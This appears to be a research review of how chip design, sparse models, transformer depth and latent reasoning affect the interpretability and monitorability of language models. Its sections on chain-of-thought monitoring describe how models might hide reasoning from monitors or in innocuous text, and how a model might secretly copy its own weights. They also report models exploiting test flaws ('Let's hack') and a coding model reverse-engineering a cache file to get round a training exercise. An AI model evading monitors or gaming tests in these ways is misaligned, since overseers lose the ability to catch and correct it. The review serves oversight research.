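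MoE sparsity does little to make a model's internals easier to read. Gao and colleagues class MoE models as dense, since almost all of their weights are nonzero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) says that the active units in such models still respond to many unrelated inputs. Knowing which experts processed a token also reveals little about what they computed. MoE may still help oversight by lowering opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of steps between two points that people can read.

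### Superposition

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal calculations. The neuron, one of the activations inside a feed-forward layer, is the natural place to begin. Researchers could read a calculation almost directly if each neuron stood for one concept, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which many concepts share the same neurons.

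Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the two neurons by the two numbers in that concept's direction and adds the results. When only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Replacing negative numbers with zero then removes the errors. When A and B occur together, the results for A and B are only 0.5 each. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but someone who sees only the first neuron's value of −0.5 cannot tell whether the model has detected B or C.

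A dense model may approximate a much larger sparse one in this way. Korznikov and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a small model trained on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers had 8,192 neurons, only eight of which could be active at once. When they trained a much narrower dense layer to imitate one of these layers, each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

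Chips built for dense computation give developers no reason to keep a model's concepts separate. A GPU usually takes as long to process a zero as any other weight, so a model that separates its concepts by setting most of its weights to zero wastes capacity that its developer has paid for.

### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

The OpenAI project forced those connections to be empty. Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Python code. Most had eight layers and read 256 tokens at a time. After every update, the training program kept the largest weights in each table and reset the rest to zero. The tables started dense, and over the first half of training the program gradually reduced the share of weights it kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also allowed only one in four activations to be nonzero.

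They then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a second training process learned which neurons and other internal channels it could delete while keeping the error below a fixed limit. It deleted a channel by freezing it at its average value, so that the channel no longer carried information about the particular text. Each model's score was the average number of connections in the remaining circuits.

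When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit for a task made the model much worse at that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 channels and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability, which suggests that researchers could learn something about ordinary models by studying sparse ones.

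Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and they could only partly understand the more complex ones. They also found it difficult to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Still, the approach offers a form of oversight that does not depend on what a model writes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls full reliance on chains of thought "a brittle strategy".

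### Whether the circuits are faithful

Small circuits are useful for oversight only if the model actually uses them. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three English-language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, the difference was smaller, and some sparse models' circuits were no smaller than the dense model's.

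Drori also found that the deletion process could produce circuits that the original model did not contain. In one test, the model had the arbitrary task of outputting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The process still found a circuit of about 30 channels that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 channels. In other circuits, a channel's meaning changed after the deletions.

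Another task required the model to match "him" or "her" to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. When the genders were the same, the full model still got 81 per cent right, but many of the circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Those circuits evidently used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

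These results weaken the 16-fold figure as a measure of how much people can understand, since a shortcut may be smaller than the real mechanism. They are less damaging to sparse training itself, because Drori blames the deletion process. Drori mostly set deleted channels to zero instead of their average, and later thought this choice may have made the circuits less faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the removal made a difference, and tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model. The fairest comparison is between two other models with the same architecture and training data, where the figure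 was 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Sparse training seems to produce a larger share of understandable weights, though most of the nonzero weights still have no simple explanation.

### How much of the penalty comes from chips

With the total number of weights held constant, OpenAI's weight-sparse models predicted text less well as more of their weights became zero, and this decline does not depend on the speed of the hardware. But widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its interpretability. Widening takes much more compute on a GPU, which processes every added zero, but it would take almost no extra compute on a chip that could skip zeros without overhead.

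Training is harder to speed up. For each table of weights, a training step does three multiplications of about the same size. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and one works out how to change each weight. The first two involve the sparse table. The third multiplies two dense tables, because the program has to consider the weights that are currently zero to decide which ones to make nonzero. A chip that skipped every zero would still have to do this third of the arithmetic, so it would speed up training by at most three times, which is small compared with the penalty of 100 to 1,000 times. Gao and colleagues think an approximation could avoid the third multiplication, but they had not built one into their training.

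Once a model is trained, its zeros stay where they are, so suitable hardware could in principle skip all of them. Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones on any chip. The numbers in a dense tile move to their arithmetic units in a fixed arrangement, but scattered weights need wiring that can carry any weight to any unit, and this wiring takes up space that could have held more arithmetic units. They are right about the space, but they don't estimate how much efficiency is lost. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic units could still be more efficient if it avoided 99.9 per cent of the work.

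Some of the penalty comes from immature methods. Many neurons in the OpenAI models stopped contributing during training, and the training procedure probably searched inefficiently for the best weights to keep. There may also be a real conflict between capability and interpretability. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger, and Gao and colleagues consider it possible that a small amount of superposition is always advantageous. The objection is therefore partly right. Hardware makes sparse models much more expensive to run, but most of the excess training cost would remain on different chips unless the training method also changed.

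### Chips that support scattered zeros

Cerebras, a company that makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, designed them to handle zeros in any arrangement. Cerebras' *Introducing Sparse Llama* (2024) reports training up to eight times faster on its CS-3 system, and a Llama model that kept its accuracy with up to 70 per cent of its weights removed. Both figures come from the vendor, and the eightfold speedup cannot result from removing 70 per cent of the weights, because skipping 70 per cent of the arithmetic makes a calculation at most 3.3 times faster. A model with 30 per cent of its weights is also far denser than the models OpenAI found easy to interpret.

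*Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (Shah, 2026) tested larger proportions of zeros. With 90 per cent zeros, the CS-3 multiplied a sparse table by a dense one up to 100 times faster than a CPU. It was up to 20 times faster at a second operation, which computes only selected entries of the product of two dense tables. A training program could use that operation to update the surviving weights without calculating changes for all the others. Beyond 99 per cent zeros, performance fell towards that of the best CPU software and sometimes below it. OpenAI's sparsest models have 99.9 per cent zeros. Shah compared the CS-3 only with CPUs, so the results don't show whether it would beat a GPU on such a model.

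Demand is also pulling this hardware toward other uses. When NVIDIA (2026) and Cerebras announced a multiyear partnership, they presented the wafer-sized chips as a way to make AI agents respond faster. Although hardware designed for scattered zeros has been on sale for years, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research from November, still reports that weight-sparse training needs substantially more computation than ordinary training.

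### Sparse explanations of dense models

Researchers may be able to get some of the benefit on existing chips, for example by restricting activations instead of weights, as Korznikov and colleagues did in their children's-story model. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a neuron from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, against 60.5 per cent for a dense model that was equally good at predicting text. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

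The sparse layers needed about four times as much arithmetic as those of an equally capable dense model, assuming the chip skipped the weights of unselected neurons where it could. The sparse model had to calculate all 8,192 neurons in a layer to find the eight largest, while the dense model had only 1,024. A fourfold increase is far below OpenAI's penalty, but the sparse model had only five layers and a vocabulary suited to small children, so the ratio could be quite different at a larger scale.

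Another option is to leave the deployed model dense and build a sparse counterpart for analysis. Gao and colleagues took a first step by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark.

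In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the extra training by approximating each table in an existing model as the product of two sparse tables. Researchers can then treat the numbers that pass between the two tables as units to examine and delete. The team applied the method to all the attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 Small. With some retraining, the resulting model had a prediction error of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training, though the smaller figure leaves out the original training of GPT-2. On two tasks, its circuits were about as small as the sparse-trained model's. On two others, deleting its circuits harmed performance, while deleting the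 sparse-trained model's circuits had almost no harmful effect.

Both models in that comparison kept about a third of their weights, so the comparison does not show that the method can match the clarity of OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also caution against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning. They applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and more recent model, but replaced only one table.

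## Why long reasoning in a transformer passes through text

When a transformer cannot finish a calculation in one forward pass, it has to write intermediate results as text, because a result from a late layer can reach the early layers only through that text. Chips run designs with few sequential steps more efficiently, so this restriction is the main link between hardware and readable reasoning.

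### Up through the layers and back as a token

When a 60-layer model processes the 500th token of a text, layer 41 receives the vector that layer 40 produced for that token. Through attention, it also receives keys and values that it computed from layer 40's vectors for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward along the text, but not down. If layer 40 computes something useful at token 500, layers 41 to 60 can use it at token 501, but layers 1 to 40 cannot.

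After the last layer, the model turns its final vector into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token and feeds it into the first layer of the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* identifies this as the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Without it, no chain of steps could run through more than the model's 60 layers, however long the text is. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry a calculation through 60,000 layers, but the calculation has to pass through a written token at least once every 60 layers.

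Developers could lengthen the hidden chain by adding layers, but doubling the number of layers at the same width roughly doubles the arithmetic per token and the memory needed for weights. Writing out the reasoning also takes arithmetic, since each token needs another forward pass. But it needs no new weights, and the model can write more for hard problems than for easy ones.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

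Complexity theorists study this kind of limit by translating programs into circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A machine with enough processors could evaluate all the gates at a given level at once, so the depth determines the shortest time the calculation can take.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a class of shallow circuits, TC⁰, can simulate any transformer that answers in a single pass. Their depth stays the same as the input grows, and their gates can count, for instance by checking whether at least half of their inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the model's numbers have just enough precision to identify any position in the text. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, such a transformer cannot solve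 systems of linear equations of every size, and it cannot decide, for every grammar and sentence, whether the grammar allows the sentence.

Changing the precision does not remove the limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to number formats far more precise than any practical model uses. Real models round every result to a fixed number of bits, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a stricter limit for these. On long enough inputs, such a transformer cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

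Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers quick to train, since a machine with enough processors can solve any problem in TC⁰ in constant time. They proposed that any architecture that parallelises as well as the transformer will have similar limits, and called this the "parallelism tradeoff". This was speculation in 2022, but the limits since found in Mamba and, to a lesser degree, Gated DeltaNet broadly support it. They also suggested that shallowness might help models learn, but had no evidence for this.

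These theorems concern inputs that grow without bound. A transformer with 60 layers might track five objects through 20 swaps without writing anything, and the theorems imply only that it will fail on some longer sequences. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating the formal results to trained models as a central challenge.

Failures with other causes are also easy to blame on depth. When a model gets a sum wrong, the reason may be what it learned rather than how many layers it has. Li and colleagues point out that TC⁰ circuits can add many long whole numbers at once. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), another survey, nonetheless lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that a constant number of layers rules out.

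### How written steps lift the limit

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates if it writes T tokens. For example, a circuit might compute "x₂ and not x₁" for the inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. In the first pass, the model looks up x₁, flips it and writes 1. In the second, it looks up x₂ and the token it has just written. Both are 1, so it writes 1 as the answer. Each pass evaluates one gate, and the result re-enters at the bottom layer, so the next pass can use all the layers to process it. A deeper circuit therefore needs more tokens but no more layers.

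The proof stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that encode each token's position. It therefore shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

The number of written steps strongly affects what a transformer can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares three rates at which the number of steps can grow with the input length, n tokens.

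| Written steps | What they add |
|---|---|
| About log n | Very little |
| About n | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, such as five objects being swapped |
| Any power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

The results for n steps and for powers of n assume slightly modified transformers. Short chains add little because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with the model's own outputs. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens if each token is 0 or 1.

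Extra steps keep helping however long the reasoning already is. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising a transformer's limit from about n tokens to n^1.01 lets it solve problems that were previously out of reach. The same holds for higher limits. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the result that a single pass cannot solve every system of linear equations.

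Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to track five objects when each move could rearrange all of them. One group of models gave only the final arrangement. A second wrote the arrangement after every move. A third had to predict the arrangement at each position in the input but could not feed its predictions back in, so it received the same extra information in training as the second group without the extra sequential steps. Only the models that wrote the steps did well, so the benefit came from the extra steps and not just from more informative training. Models that gave only the answer mostly stayed near 20 per cent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. On a sum that can be done in parallel, shallow models in the third group managed inputs of moderate length without writing steps.

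Evidence from larger models points the same way but is less clear. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps improved scores only on benchmarks with inherently serial problems. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model answered 20.6 per cent of school mathematics questions correctly with written steps and 5.2 per cent without. In another early test, the success rate of OpenAI's Codex fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. A limit on depth could explain this pattern, but so could a fixed chance of a mistake at each operation.

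The content of the text matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model more forward passes but carried no intermediate results back to the bottom layer.

### Counting the hidden steps

The theorems describe how limits change as inputs grow, but they do not give a number for a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) provides one. It measures the length of the longest calculation a model can perform without passing through something people can read.

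The calculation of opaque serial depth treats everything the model does in answering a prompt as one large circuit, in which the output of each forward pass feeds the next. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points in this circuit are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest number of gates on any path from one readable point to the next, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. A limit on the circuit's size rules out giant tables that list the answer to every possible input.

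They count gates instead of layers because it is unclear what counts as a layer. Rescaling a vector, for example, could be its own layer or part of another.

The simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so a layer takes only as many steps as one neuron. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results.

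| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the products | Replace negatives with zero | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add only two steps, one for each sum. Inserting another hidden layer of four neurons would add four steps.

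Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 62 | 11,662 |

Most layers in the smallest model contribute 169 steps each. Of these, 77 come from seven sums over a vector of 1,152 numbers, 47 from sums over other vectors and over the preceding tokens, and 45 from single operations. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the growth went into wider layers. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

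The largest model can perform up to about 11.7 million sequential steps while writing a chain of 1,000 tokens, but at most 11,662 of them between one token and the next.

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable, so the calculation uses a circuit known to work, and a shallower one may exist. An upper bound is useful for safety because it limits how much hidden sequential work a model could do, but it does not show how much of that capacity a trained model uses or which tasks fit within it. Small differences between models may also reflect how carefully someone simplified each circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program to automate the calculation gave results about 28 per cent higher than their hand calculations.

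That program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that MoE probably lowers opaque serial depth.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the MoE model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B had 48, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The program also measured the MoE model on 512 tokens and Gemma at full length, though this makes little difference. Some of the remaining gap may come from Gemma's extra rescaling steps. An expert is an ordinary feed-forward layer, so replacing one large layer with many experts does not make the calculation shallower. MoE would reduce depth indirectly if developers used it to add parameters side by side instead of stacking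 more layers. Data-centre chips do favour that choice, so in this case the hardware may make oversight easier.

### How depth grows in other designs

Architectures differ from one another much more than Gemma models do. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens in the text, and C the number of reasoning steps the model carries out in vectors instead of words. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the examples are useful only for comparison. The examples assume 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers, a text of 32,768 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps.

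| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 1,680 |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | About 427,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) | 16.8 million |
| Memory of unreadable vectors | No bound | None |

In a recurrent network, a hidden path can go up through the layers or sideways from one token's state to the next, so depth grows with the length of the text. The network still needs tokens to continue its calculation, but they need not contain any of the reasoning.

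A latent chain of thought feeds the final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so each step of reasoning adds the depth of a full forward pass. The formula assumes that nobody can read the vectors, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether researchers could learn to decode some of them. Memory that persists between conversations could add even more depth, because a model could load a stored vector, work on it and save the result any number of times.

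The formula for recurrent networks does not apply to Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, because a parallel scan can compute their states in far fewer sequential steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a variant of the measure, called NLS depth, and classifies both architectures as only moderately deeper than a transformer. A return to recurrence would therefore not necessarily allow long hidden reasoning.

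A short forward pass also doesn't guarantee that long reasoning passes through text. Looped transformers apply the same layers several times before producing a token, and some versions save memory by sharing stored keys and values between repetitions. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) points out that an early repetition at one token can then read what a late repetition stored at the previous token. Information can therefore return from late repetitions to early ones without passing through the text, so the hidden chain of reasoning could grow with every token even if each token gets only a few repetitions.

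### Needing to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal misconduct. One is that when a task needs more sequential steps than a forward pass allows, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. According to the paper, this probably applies to many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer without being noticed, which would take planning.

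The other reason is propensity. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. This habit helps monitors catch misconduct on easier tasks, but it is less dependable than necessity. It could weaken if a model learns that someone is monitoring its reasoning, or if a developer penalises long chains to save money. The paper says it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

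A new architecture with greater hidden depth would immediately reduce the number of tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning, but the habit of writing it out could survive for some time. Monitoring might therefore appear to work as well as before, even on tasks where models no longer needed to do so.

The necessity argument is strongest for hard tasks that are also serial. A task can also be hard because it requires rare knowledge or comparing many possibilities, but a transformer can do both largely in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result suggesting that some planning problems are serial. If the usual conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve a general form of planning under uncertainty. But a particular harmful plan might be short, or similar to one in the training data. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concedes that some dangerous actions need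 little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important work.

### Why people can read what the model writes

Limited depth forces a model to write tokens during long reasoning, but it does not determine what the tokens mean. A model could in principle use "apple" to record that it had carried a one. In *abstract chain of thought*, a method that Sheffield and colleagues discuss, researchers add new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to reason with them, without encouraging any connection to human language. The model has the same layers as before, so it must still write tokens to reason at length. Since people cannot read these tokens, the model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps, as in a latent chain.

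Ordinary models write readable text because they learn in pretraining to predict text that people wrote, which they do best by using words roughly as people do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the resulting tendency a "natural language prior". Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this prior to keep the reasoning readable only when training directly rewards imitating human text or producing text that people approve of, and any other incentives are weak.

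Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the second condition because it rewards any chain of thought that leads to a correct answer, whether or not people can follow it. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged this pressure much weaker than the influence of pretraining in current models, but warned that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that. They suggest testing for its effects by replacing a model's reasoning with a paraphrase. If performance falls, the model may have been using something in the text other than its ordinary meaning. The model may also be unused to the new wording, so a fair test first trains it on some paraphrased reasoning.

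The way models choose tokens offers some further protection. During training, error signals can pass back through the layers of a forward pass, but not through the choice of a token. Training therefore cannot directly adjust earlier tokens to make them more useful to later passes, the way it adjusts the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Sheffield and colleagues think reasoning is especially likely to become hard to monitor if error signals can pass back through its intermediate steps.

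The transformer's architecture only partly explains why its reasoning is readable. A transformer needs to write out long reasoning because its depth is limited, a limit developers accepted largely because it lets them train on parallel chips. The writing is readable mostly because the model learned from human text, and a model trained on that text would have some tendency to write readably on any chip. Better hardware for sequential computation could remove the need to write reasoning out without changing that tendency. More reinforcement learning could make the writing unreadable even if the hardware stayed the same.

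Hardware and human text reinforce each other in one respect, because human writing lets a transformer learn long sequential procedures without giving up parallel training. Merrill and Sabharwal compare each written token to a state in a recurrent network. An ordinary recurrent network has to compute its states in order during training, but a worked solution in the training data already contains the intermediate results, so a chip can process them all at once. There is no comparable supply of ready-made examples for reasoning in vectors.

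### Readable reasoning can still mislead

A model that has to reason in text can still leave out important parts of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that even on a hard task, the text might contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part stays in the activations. The thousands of sequential operations between tokens could be enough to hide it, especially if the decision to misbehave is simple and only its execution needs long reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that transformers can in principle hide calculations in ordinary-looking text in a way that no monitor could detect, and they expect that deliberate training would eventually produce a model that evades monitors.

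Developers could make written reasoning less revealing without intending to. One proposed safeguard is to train a model against monitors that see only its final output, so that it has no direct incentive to disguise its chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can fail in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and also produce safe-looking reasoning. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also rewards the reasoning that led to it. The paper introduces two countermeasures, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

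## What it costs to reason in vectors instead of text

A latent chain of thought lets a model reason at length by passing on vectors instead of writing tokens. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or neuralese when the chains are long and nobody can read them. Any GPU can run it, but training is expensive because the model must compute the vectors one after another. How much this expense matters depends on how a developer divides its spending between training on existing text and training on text the model generates.

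### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the idea at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They named their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A Coconut model reads the question as any transformer would, then a marker switches it to latent mode. In this mode, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight into the first layer of the next pass instead of producing a token. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", another marker switches the model back to language, and it writes any remaining steps and the answer.

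Nobody has examples of correct continuous thoughts for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and gradually removed them. A problem with three written steps would go through four stages.

| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Steps 1, 2 and 3 in words |
| 1 | One vector, then steps 2 and 3 in words |
| 2 | Two vectors, then step 3 in words |
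| 3 | Three vectors |

At each stage, training scores the model only on the text that remains, so a vector has to help the model predict that text but need not encode the sentence it replaced. Error signals can also pass back through the whole chain of vectors, which is the feature Sheffield and colleagues warned about.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason in vectors and compared it with versions trained to write out their reasoning or to answer immediately. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and ProsQA, a planning test that links made-up categories in a network and asks which of two categories a character belongs to.

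| Training method | GSM8K (% correct) | ProsQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with pause markers instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

On ProsQA, Coconut used 14.2 tokens per problem, counting each vector as a token, while written reasoning used 49.4. On GSM8K, Coconut used 8.2 instead of 25.0, but got fewer problems right than written reasoning did.

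Hao and colleagues think Coconut did well on ProsQA because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. To test this, they made the model continue in words after one or two vectors and recorded the probability of each possible next word. In one problem, the most probable word after the first vector was "lempus", at only 33 per cent. After the second, it was "rorpus", at 87 per cent, which follows from a different first step. A model that writes its most probable word at each step would already have written "lempus" and continued from there.

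The other rows of the table weaken this explanation. Models that went through the same stages without any vectors did almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain came from gradually removing written steps. Written reasoning was also a weak baseline on ProsQA, scoring less than one point above answering immediately. The vectors made a clearer difference on GSM8K, where they recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off that fits this pattern: choosing tokens commits a model to one path, which allows precise calculation but makes early mistakes more damaging.

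Coconut's vectors could be partly decoded. When Hao and colleagues converted the model's first continuous thought on a math problem into tokens, the result often matched an intermediate value in the calculation. But the model was small and had learned these short chains from written solutions, so longer chains may be harder to decode.

### One pass for text, many for vectors

Suppose a model with 60 layers is learning from a worked solution of 1,000 tokens. The tokens already exist, so the chip can compute layer 1 for all of them together, then layer 2, and so on, for a total of 60 layer computations in sequence. If the solution is replaced with 1,000 continuous thoughts, each thought is the input to the next, so the chip cannot start layer 1 for the second thought until it has finished layer 60 for the first. It has to run 1,000 passes in order, then one more to score the text that follows,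 which makes 60,060 layer computations in sequence. Training also has to work backward through the same sequence to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors.

The total arithmetic is similar, because the chip can store the keys and values from earlier passes instead of recomputing them. But each pass handles only one new vector per problem, so the chip is mostly idle, as with an LSTM, unless it trains on hundreds of problems at once. Even then, the 1,001 passes have to run one after another. Hao and colleagues used at most six continuous thoughts per problem, which needs only seven passes, but they still list training efficiency as a problem for future work.

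*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, suggests that the leading laboratories had not adopted neuralese because the gain in performance was probably too small to justify giving up parallel training. If that is right, models still reason in readable text partly because sequential computation is expensive.

### How much a token leaves out

The usual argument for reasoning in vectors is that a token carries very little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, while a final vector of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many. When the model passes on only a token, it has to recompute everything else the last layer computed or retrieve it through attention.

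That ratio exaggerates the loss. Both figures are maximum capacities, and much of what a vector contains may be useless for the next step. The next pass also receives more than the token, since each layer can still read the keys and values it stored on earlier passes.

A better test is to add the wider channel and measure the improvement. Huang, He and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) by carrying a vector from each token's pass into the next. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text, where lower is better. With the same training compute, a model with 2.1 billion parameters scored 0.695 with the extra channel and 0.699 without it, an improvement of about 0.6 per cent from a channel thousands of times wider. But most text takes little reasoning to predict, so the benefit could be larger on hard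 problems.

### What developers would give up

Written reasoning is easier to learn because people have produced so much of it. When Coconut was trained without the stages that began from written solutions, it scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, lower than the 16.5 per cent scored by a model trained to answer immediately. So the vectors helped only after the model had learned from written solutions. Customers also want code, emails and explanations, so a model that reasoned in a very different form would have to translate its results into text.

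Text also gives reinforcement learning the variety it needs. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Because the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, 16 attempts can follow 16 different lines of reasoning. A continuous thought is a fixed function of what came before, so 16 attempts at the same question would go through identical vectors and could differ only in the text that follows. If they all gave the same answer, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them. A developer could add random noise to the vectors, but would need enough to change the reasoning without ruining it. When a model reasons in text, its token probabilities already restrict the variation to plausible continuations.

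Readable attempts also help engineers find out what went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training a coding model partly on exercises in which it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature by reverse-engineering the format of a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered such workarounds with "agentic monitoring tools", but does not say whether those tools read the model's reasoning. A record of the model's commands might have been enough to reveal the workarounds.

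Cursor also corrects mistakes where they occur. If the model calls a nonexistent tool, the training program inserts a written hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and then trains the model to behave as if it had seen the hint. This matters more as attempts get longer, because it is hard to tell from a single score at the end of hundreds of thousands of tokens which decision was wrong. If a model reasoned in vectors, an engineer could still correct a bad tool call but would have trouble finding where the reasoning behind it went wrong.

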